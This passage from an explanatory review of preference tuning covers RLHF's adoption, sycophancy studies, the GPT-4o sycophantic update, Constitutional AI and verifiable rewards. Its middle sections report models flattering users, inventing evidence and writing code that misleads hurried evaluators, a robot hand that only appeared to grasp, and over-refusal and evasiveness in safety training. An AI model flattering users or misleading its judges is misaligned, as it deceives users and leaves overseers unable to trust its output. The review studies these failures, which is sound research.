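| Gemma (Google) | 2024 | Compared pairs of answers | Reward model, reinforcement learning |
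| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | Chose an answer and sometimes improved it | Reward model, DPO |
| Qwen 2 (Alibaba) | 2024 | Ranked several answers | DPO on fixed pairs, then on new ones |

Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023 without any training on human feedback. Only five months later, it released Llama 2, which it had tuned using more than a million human comparisons.

The companies varied widely in how much they disclosed. Chalkidis graded each answer from 0 to 4 and found high-quality information for only three of the six families (GPT, Claude and Llama), and only in their early reports. For Gemma, Google didn't disclose the number of comparisons or any details about who made them. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic no longer explained how they used human comparisons in training. The evidence that preference tuning was the default is therefore much better for models from 2022 to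 2024 than for later ones.

Chalkidis studied only five leading developers and left out the French company Mistral because it documents so little about alignment. But other developers used preference tuning too. In their 2024 survey, Winata and colleagues also list Mistral's models, Microsoft's Phi, Nvidia's Nemotron, Command-R and Reka among those trained on preferences, along with multilingual models such as Aya.

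### What it beat

Before OpenAI released InstructGPT, two projects, FLAN and T0, had already used a cheaper way to teach models to follow instructions. They took public datasets for tasks such as classification and translation, rewrote the tasks as instructions, and fine-tuned models on them. This needed no new labels because the datasets already contained the answers.

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on the FLAN and T0 collections and compared both versions with InstructGPT on customers' prompts. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Both versions were better than plain GPT-3, but only about as good as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt.

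Ouyang and colleagues point to two differences between public datasets and what real users ask for. First, researchers build public datasets around tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while about 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Second, the requests in public datasets are less varied than those real users make.

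Much of this result came from training on demonstrations, although it is often described as a victory for learning from preferences. The SFT model, which had learned only from labellers' demonstrations, also beat the FLAN and T0 versions, winning about 70% and 73% of the time respectively. Training on realistic requests with answers written by people was therefore enough to beat the public datasets without any comparisons. Adding comparisons improved the model further, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model by a similar margin.

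The comparison also favored InstructGPT because the test prompts, like its training prompts, came from customers trying out an earlier version of the model. FLAN and T0 would probably have done better on a test with more classification and translation. But a company selling access to a model cares most about the requests its customers make, and on those InstructGPT had a large lead.

### A small addition to the bill

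Computing power was no obstacle to preference tuning. Ouyang and colleagues reported that training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations per second for a day.

Even the smallest InstructGPT had beaten the full-sized GPT-3, so the researchers concluded that investing more in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for their customers' requests. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post announcing the release, explains that so little training could have this effect because it "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with a prompt.

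Low compute requirements can't be the whole explanation, because SFT needed even less compute, at 4.9 petaflop/s-days. The compute figures also leave out the labellers' pay, which later became the larger worry for many teams. But they do show that a company that had already paid for a large base model risked little by trying preference tuning.

Preference tuning also took away little of the model's ability, because mixing pretraining text into InstructGPT's training had kept this loss, known as the alignment tax, low. If customers had found the safer, more obliging model noticeably worse at their tasks, OpenAI would have had trouble making it the default.

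### Why not reward what a program can check?

Verifiable rewards, such as a point for a correct answer in mathematics, cost almost nothing per answer, and a model can't earn them by flattering a labeller. But they only became prominent in 2025, with reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

One reason is that most requests have no correct answer to check against. Ouyang and colleagues illustrate their customers' prompts with a request for a story about a bear who goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. A program could check whether the story mentions a seal, but not whether it is good. In its post, OpenAI also says it used human preferences because simple automatic metrics don't fully capture its safety and alignment goals. Rewards from automatic checks would have had the same weakness as FLAN and T0, training the model mainly on the kinds of task that customers seldom brought.

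Early base models were probably also too weak at reasoning to benefit much from this kind of training. A model learns from a check only if some of its attempts pass. Suppose it solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts at each problem. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%, so nearly all the computing goes to problems it learns nothing from. If it succeeds one time in five, the chance is 97%.

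Labellers can usually say which of two poor answers is better, so comparisons give a weak model a useful signal from the start.

The explanation fits the experiment by Xu and colleagues in which PPO learned from software tests, since their model could already solve 15% of the problems after SFT. It is still more of an inference than the point about open-ended requests, because a team that tried automatic checks on a weak model in 2021 and failed would have had little reason to publish.

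### A product people could try

OpenAI was selling InstructGPT before most researchers had heard of it. The company had offered early versions in a trial for more than a year when it made the models the default, and it described the release as the first use of its alignment research in a product. Customers could see the difference without a benchmark. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), which reported the change the same day, gave an example from project co-leader Jan Leike. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might offer to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, while InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon and took pictures of what they saw.

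The trial also supplied most of the training prompts, which competitors without customers had to pay labellers to write.

The models on sale learned from the same human feedback as those in the paper, but through a "slightly different training method", according to a footnote in OpenAI's post. Their success is therefore good evidence of demand for models trained on human feedback, but weaker evidence for PPO in particular.

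ChatGPT brought the approach to the general public in November 2022. OpenAI trained it with RLHF in much the same way as InstructGPT, and Zhou (2026), in *The Post-training Process OpenAI Used for ChatGPT*, attributes its large improvement over GPT-3 to the post-training pipeline. It is impossible to say how much of ChatGPT's popularity came from preference tuning, because it was also free, had a simple chat window and ran on a better base model than the original GPT-3. This hardly mattered to competitors, who had a successful product to match and a published description of how OpenAI had trained InstructGPT. Meta, for example, measured each new version of Llama 2 against ChatGPT.

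From 2023, public rankings gave developers another reason to use preference tuning. On Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks the models by these votes. Preference tuning trains a model to win this kind of comparison, so it was an obvious way to seek a high ranking. Chatbot Arena may help explain why developers kept investing in the method, but not why they started, because OpenAI and Anthropic had settled on it before the site opened.

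Smaller teams adopted preference tuning once public comparison data and DPO let them do it with few resources. Large companies also switched to DPO, as the table shows for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.

### Pictures

Image generators had an even clearer need for human judgment, because the standard automatic measure of their quality was misleading. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real photographs and does not use the prompts. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare images that nine models generated from 100 captions. The correlation between the models' FID ranking and the human ranking was −0.90, so people tended to prefer the models that did worse on FID. Nine models is a small sample, but a developer who trained for a better FID could easily have made the images worse.

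One alternative to paid labelling was a website where people typed a prompt, saw two images and clicked on the better one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one. The experiments used 583,747 of these choices, made by 4,375 people. Unlike paid labellers, who have no personal interest in the requests they judge, these users wanted the images they asked for.

The team trained a reward model, PickScore, with much the same loss as InstructGPT's. It predicted users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for guessing (ties count for half). The researchers call this "superhuman", which is generous because the experts were their friends and colleagues, who knew the prompt but not what the user had in mind. When PickScore chose the best of several images, people preferred its choice to the image model's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. Part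 of that gain may come from the prompts, since the team also added phrases such as "award-winning" to some of them.

Choosing among finished images leaves the generator unchanged. To train the generator itself, researchers adapted DPO into a method called Diffusion-DPO. DPO needs the probability of each answer, which is hard to calculate for a picture, because these models start from random noise and remove it step by step. The adapted method adds noise to both images in a pair and measures how accurately the model can undo it. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives a version for Alibaba's image model:

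loss = −log σ( −β (D − D₀) )

Here *D* is the error on the chosen image minus the error on the rejected one for the model being trained, and *D*₀ is the same difference for the frozen copy. The loss falls as the model gets better at reconstructing the kind of image people chose relative to the kind they rejected. To create the data, Alibaba's annotators picked the best and worst of several images made from the same prompt.

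*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, tested Diffusion-DPO on models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. Training lasted only 4,000 steps for the smaller model and 2,000 for the larger, and adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. About three people then voted on the images for each of 128 captions. They preferred the tuned models for general quality and for following the prompt, and the tuned models also spelled words in images better. With fewer than 400 votes per comparison, the test was too small to detect a slight preference.

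Comparisons have remained popular for images. *ImageReward* (2023) used 137,000 expert comparisons to train a reward model and then fine-tuned generators on its scores, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) still trains on the Pick-a-Pic data. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, finds variants of GRPO in many recent industrial systems. It explains that preference methods are appealing because people are often more reliable when they compare two images than when they score one. Christiano and colleagues made the same argument for robots in 2017.

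### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, often describe things that aren't in the image. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) used preference tuning to reduce this in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. They paid about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons. Crowdworkers had to choose the answer with fewer invented details, and consider helpfulness only if neither answer contained any.

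The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 86.3 to 94.1 on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers relative to its own. In one example, the team showed the models an image of a parked motorcycle and asked for the rider's gender. The SFT model said the rider was a man. The RLHF model said it couldn't tell from the image, which is better, though it didn't plainly say that nobody was on the motorcycle.

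Ordinary RLHF, copied from text models, raised the LLaVA-Bench score to 93.4 but left the score on a test of invented details at 1.8, the same as after SFT. The policy had learned to write longer answers, and the reward model wasn't good enough at detecting false claims in them. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model captions of each image to check answers against. They also penalised length and, on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, wrong answers. With these changes, the score on the invented-details test rose to 2.1. By 2023, one of the first teams to apply RLHF beyond text was already adding automatic checks to learned preferences.

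These results are limited because GPT-4 judged both tests, and on the second it relied on written descriptions and a reference answer because it could not see the images. The second test also had only 96 questions, and short or evasive answers can do well on it. Comparisons are harder to collect for multimodal models than for text models. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) points out that people have to judge how the words relate to the picture, which makes good data more expensive, and that very few good public reward models exist. Even so, *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) names RLHF and DPO as the two main techniques for aligning such models. Preference tuning for speech is further behind, and only a handful of studies existed when Winata and colleagues wrote their survey.

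### Merit or imitation?

A sceptic could accept these results but doubt that they explain why everyone chose the same method. Developers may have copied OpenAI because it was ahead and had published a recipe when few others had.

OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, the first companies to adopt preference tuning, did not discover its merits independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. Six people wrote the 2017 paper on robots and Atari games. Of these, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown went on to co-found Anthropic, Jan Leike co-led the InstructGPT project at OpenAI, and Shane Legg had already co-founded DeepMind. Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT before leading Anthropic's paper on helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

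Later developers appear to have copied their goals from earlier work, and may well have copied the method too. Chalkidis found that all six model families aim for some version of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and suggests that their developers were "simply following the literature". That remark is about goals, so the point about methods is an inference.

The alternatives had not been tested fairly either. Ouyang and colleagues write that comparisons are "not necessarily the most efficient way of providing an alignment signal" and suggest that labellers could instead correct a model's answers or write critiques of them, but they did not test either idea against comparisons. LIMA succeeded with 1,000 good examples only in 2023, after the largest companies had built their data collection around comparisons.

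Copying is a weaker explanation for what developers did next. They dropped the expensive or awkward parts of the recipe, often replacing PPO with DPO and human labellers with AI models, but kept the comparisons. When Meta had annotators correct answers for Llama 3, it ranked the corrected answers above the chosen and rejected ones, so even an alternative to comparisons became preference data. Companies that were merely copying would have had little reason to be so selective. Some later experiments also support keeping comparisons. In one, Olmo 3 got worse when trained to imitate a stronger model's answers but improved when trained to prefer those answers to bad ones.

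Preference tuning probably spread so quickly, and its early versions were so similar, because developers imitated one another. Merit better explains why comparisons outlasted the rest of the original recipe. Their survival shows that they were worth keeping, but not that they were the best use of the labellers' time.

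## Which human errors and biases does it pass on?

Preference tuning trains a model to write what judges choose, and judges sometimes choose for reasons they would reject if they thought about them. A mistake that many judges share looks the same in the data as a real preference, so the reward model learns it and the policy then learns to exploit it. A mild example is when judges prefer a padded answer because they mistake its length for thoroughness.

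*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what developers want, such as correctness, from what people approve of in the few minutes they have to judge an answer. If a policy exploits quirks of the reward model that people don't share, people notice that its answers are bad. But if it exploits weaknesses in people's judgment, it also does well in human evaluations, so developers may think it has improved.

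### Why do assistants flatter?

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found four forms of it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback:

- Biased feedback. The assistants commented on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. Their comments were more positive if the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative if the user disliked it.
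- Giving way. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, even after stating high confidence. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.
- Following a hint. If the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least.
- Repeating mistakes. Users credited famous poems to the wrong poet. The assistants often went along with this, although they could name the right poet when asked.

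The team analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data to find out whether human judgments encourage this behaviour. GPT-4 recorded how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used the differences to predict which answer people chose. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

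Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers, and whether truthfulness or agreement mattered more could depend on the question.

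Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would score agreement above truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write answers that endorsed them, keeping the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored these answers above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the false answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still won 45% of the time.

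Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. They also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them had stated the misconception themselves, so their choices show how persuasive a false answer can be rather than how much people like being agreed with. The false answers were also far more polished than those a model would normally write.

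Using the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to follow wrong hints or repeat users' mistakes, but biased feedback and repeated mistakes both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and SFT probably contributed too. The same reward model favoured less sycophantic answers when the researchers started the conversation with a request for truthfulness. This suggests that it could recognise such answers, and that part of the problem was what it had learned to reward.

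### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, as well as flattering them.

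OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

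Like a comparison of two answers, a thumbs-up on a single answer records approval. It also comes from the person the model might be flattering, whereas a hired labeller usually has less at stake.

Before launch, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

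By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trial users like the model. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback.

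The episode is strong evidence that rewarding users' approval can make a real product sycophantic, and that asking users whether they like the product may not reveal the problem. It is weaker evidence against comparisons by paid labellers, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its existing reward was apparently keeping sycophancy down.

### What have measurements in 2026 found?

Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a model judge both how far an answer agreed with a user's claim and whether the claim deserved agreement. They applied this to Anthropic's data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries. The gap in the table is how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

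| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, which counts against the theory that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer flattery. The preference also depends on who is judging and what they are asked to do. Voters on Chatbot Arena strongly favoured agreement on moral claims that called for correction, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured answers that agreed less.

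Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets. Even a weak preference like this can matter, because reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model may learn from justified agreement that agreement in general earns reward. The DPO stage that made Olmo 3 more sycophantic used pairs that no person had judged, so sycophancy can increase without human labels.

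Current assistants remain sycophantic, but they don't seem to be getting steadily worse. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, a small but statistically clear increase, then fell back to 1.48 in 3.0.

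The effects on users may also be milder than people expect. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 participants make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it. Yet people who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite.

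The likely explanation is that even slanted advice contained useful information. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the two sides converged less, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. So people do not reward unlimited flattery, at least when they have a decision to make. The experiment provides little evidence about conversations with angry or distressed people, which were the kind that worried OpenAI.

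### Errors that judges cannot see

Human judges can penalise only the mistakes they notice. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The people giving feedback saw only a flat image, and the hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, where it appeared to be grasping.

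The text equivalent is an answer that sounds well informed. Anthropic's reward models scored a subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". The wrong answer opened by claiming to have searched Google and named a government website as its source. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the largest reward model got 86% of such test comparisons right but was confidently wrong on three, all of which paired an admission of ignorance with a thorough, misleading answer. These results show a weakness that training could exploit, but they don't show that training did exploit it.

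Wen and colleagues tested whether training exploits it. One 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and a model of the same size wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The team paid the evaluators more for correct verdicts.

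Human approval rose after reinforcement learning, but correctness hardly changed. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy software tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

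The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that people found hard to read, so they relied on a few simple tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. The reward in the programming task came from two easy tests that stood in for the way people check code, not from human comparisons.

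Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that faults in the set-up produced much of this effect. The training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading questions could no longer be answered, and the reward model never saw the passage. Since the policy could not learn to answer correctly and the reward model could not check its answers, training could only make the answers sound right.

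Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving both models the full passages. They also used a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

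They did not repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two experiments. The original team defends the design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They write that training software commonly cuts long inputs and that real judges don't have time to check long sources either.

The critique is convincing about the size of the effect. Wen and colleagues' human results still show that people in a hurry accept many well-argued wrong answers, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead when the models can find correct answers. Chandna and colleagues do accept that an incentive to mislead exists.

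### Giving the judges an AI critic

If human judges miss errors, another model could point them out. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, to write comments on faulty code. People who miss bugs may also be unable to tell a good comment from a bad one, so the team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and they already knew which bugs a good critique should find. The team used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

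CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labellers had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks that did not involve code.

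CriticGPT's main fault was inventing bugs, which could lead a judge to reject good work. Longer critiques listed more real problems but also more invented ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could edit or delete them, wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone and included fewer invented problems than the model alone.

This is promising for errors that are hard to notice but easy to confirm, such as a security hole in a program. But the experiments measured the quality of critiques, not whether a model trained on the improved judgments wrote better code. CriticGPT also learned from human rankings, so a critic trained without known bugs could learn merely to sound perceptive.

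### Whose preferences count?

Even perfectly careful judges would pass on their own tastes and values. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT mostly learned the preferences of its labellers and of the researchers who instructed them. People who used the products that OpenAI's customers built with it had no direct say. According to Casper and colleagues, roughly half the labellers were from the Philippines or Bangladesh, and roughly half were aged 25 to 34.

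*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an attempt to hear from more people. Each of its 1,500 participants first wrote a short "constitution" describing how an AI should behave. Together they then held 8,011 conversations with language models and scored 68,371 answers, and the researchers encouraged them to discuss values and controversial subjects. Each score is linked to a profile of the person who gave it. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, participants came from 75 countries, and the UK and US samples, of 300 people each, matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, so the dataset is broad but far from representative of humanity.

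Recruiting a wider group does not settle how to handle disagreement among its members. A standard reward model treats disagreement as noise and gives each answer one score, so the majority tends to win. The score also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. In an example from Casper and colleagues, one kind of answer always seems worth 1, while another seems worth 10 in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest. The first wins 60% of comparisons, although the second is worth 4 on average. If the 40% are a group of people, the majority's mild preference overrides their strong one.

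One remedy is to record the disagreement in the reward model. The reward models in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) estimate a mean and a variance for each answer, or a distribution over ten categories, instead of a single score. A developer can then distinguish an answer that divides people from one that everybody finds mediocre, but still has to decide what to do about the disagreement.

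Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, address a newer form of the problem. Developers increasingly use AI models to predict what different people would prefer, and the predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. With a limited budget for real labels, the method chooses the comparison with the largest estimated gain in welfare, which is approximately:

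expected reduction in error × *w* × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Here *U* measures how accurately the labels collected so far represent the person, up to a maximum of 1, and *w* is any extra weight the developer gives to that person's group. The setting ρ controls how strongly the method favours people whom the labels represent badly. At ρ = 1, it does not favour them. At ρ = −5, the same improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for someone whose *U* is 0.7 as for someone whose *U* is 0.9. After each choice, the method updates that person's *U* and chooses again.

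The researchers replaced 20% of the AI labels with true ones and trained a 4-billion-parameter model by DPO. In predicting preferences, this closed 75–86% of the gap between training only on AI labels and only on true ones. But the training experiments used simulated people with artificial preferences. The method also makes the value judgment explicit, but the developer still has to make it by choosing *w* and ρ.

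Another option is to adapt answers to each user instead of looking for one that suits everybody. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the failed update, OpenAI concedes that a single default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users. But adapting to each user can bring sycophancy back. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Even an earlier conversation with somebody else raised it, while a long stretch of neutral text lowered it slightly.

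### Which of these problems can better methods fix?

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into those that better methods could solve and fundamental ones that would need something other than RLHF, though they call the boundary soft. Their solvable problems include unrepresentative labellers, labellers with harmful opinions, careless mistakes, and judges who see only part of the situation. Their fundamental problems include tasks too difficult for people to judge, people's susceptibility to being misled, and the attempt to represent a diverse society with one reward function.

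Of the fixable problems, labeller recruitment has improved most, thanks to PRISM and Community Alignment. But both are public research datasets, and the leading companies disclose too little to show whether their own labellers have become more representative.

The difficulty of judging hard tasks now looks partly fixable, at least for code. A contractor working with CriticGPT is still a person giving feedback, so assisted judging fits within RLHF. It should work less well when an answer has no definite error to point out, as with advice or contested moral questions.

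The problem of disagreement between people is only partly solved. Researchers can now model it and decide deliberately whose preferences need more attention, but a model with one default behaviour still has to favour some people over others. Researchers have made the least progress on the risk of models misleading their judges. An AI critic can expose a false claim, but it can also report a fault that doesn't exist, and the judge then has to check two persuasive models instead of one.

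## What have other kinds of reward taken over?

CriticGPT helped people judge answers, but by the time OpenAI built it, developers had already begun to replace human labels, starting with those about harm.

### A constitution instead of labels about harm

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless without human labels about harm. Instead, they wrote 16 short principles and had a model apply them. They did this partly because Anthropic's earlier assistant had become evasive after crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers. They also wanted transparency, since 16 principles are much easier to read and understand than tens of thousands of comparisons.

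The first stage is supervised and starts from a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to point out what is harmful in its answer, and it replies that hacking is an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal. Finally, they instruct it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against hacking. They did this critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 red-teaming prompts, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful.

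The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when they rewrote the answer without a critique. The team kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each red-teaming prompt. A separate feedback model reads the conversation, both answers and one principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. Training uses the probability that the feedback model gives to each answer, which carries more information than a bare choice. If it gives answer A 80% and answer B 20%, the loss for the reward model is:

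loss = −0.8 log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.2 log σ(r(B) − r(A))

This loss is lowest when A's score is 1.39 higher than B's, so a single label conveys how strong the preference is. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. However, when the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. The team had to limit them to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the assistant learned to give more extreme answers.

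From there the procedure is ordinary RLHF. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels about harm. The new models also explained their objections and almost never gave evasive answers. But the test favoured them, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the people who supplied the older labels had judged only harm. The results therefore reflect a change in instructions as well as the switch from human to model labels, and fresh human labels might have closed some of the gap. Still, rewriting a principle and having a model relabel the data is much cheaper than paying people to compare everything again.

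Over-optimisation remained a problem with this method. Models trained for too long became harsh, or told most people who sent a red-teaming prompt that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Anthropic's earlier assistants had similarly recommended therapy to everyone.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI turned the company's safety policy into simple statements that are true or false of an answer, such as that it contains an apology or passes judgment on the user. A model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the reward is a weighted sum of these estimates plus the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. On a measure that penalises both unsafe answers and over-refusal, this approach scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human safety labels.

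### AI judges of general quality

A written policy works well for judging harm. General helpfulness is vaguer, but AI models soon took over many comparisons of helpfulness too. Zephyr's preference data came from UltraFeedback, a dataset Cui, Yuan and colleagues released in 2023, in which GPT-4 scored responses for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), by Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google, compared policies trained in the same way on AI labels and on human labels. People preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries to the SFT model's 71% of the time. The figure for the human-feedback policy was 73%, and people had no clear preference between the two policies' summaries. On harmlessness, people rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy.

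This is good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones on tasks where a typical person's quick judgment is the standard. It is less informative about errors that both people and models miss. An AI judge learned many of its preferences from people, and it can share their bias toward long or confident answers.

### Rewards that a program can compute

For mathematics and programming, developers could drop preferences altogether. Tülu 3's training ended with a short run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), using roughly 10,000 prompts. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, credit the Tülu 3 paper with the name.

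The same idea became the main part of post-training in DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. According to Lambert, DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a base model with no SFT. More than 100,000 of R1-Zero's solutions, after filtering, became SFT data for R1. DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until scores stopped improving. Next, it used rejection sampling to build a new SFT set of about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning problems. Only the final round of reinforcement learning added reward models for general preferences.

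R1 learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced the year before. In place of PPO's value function, GRPO has the policy answer the same prompt several times and uses the group's average as its estimate of how well an answer should do. Each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes the policy towards or away from it, is:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

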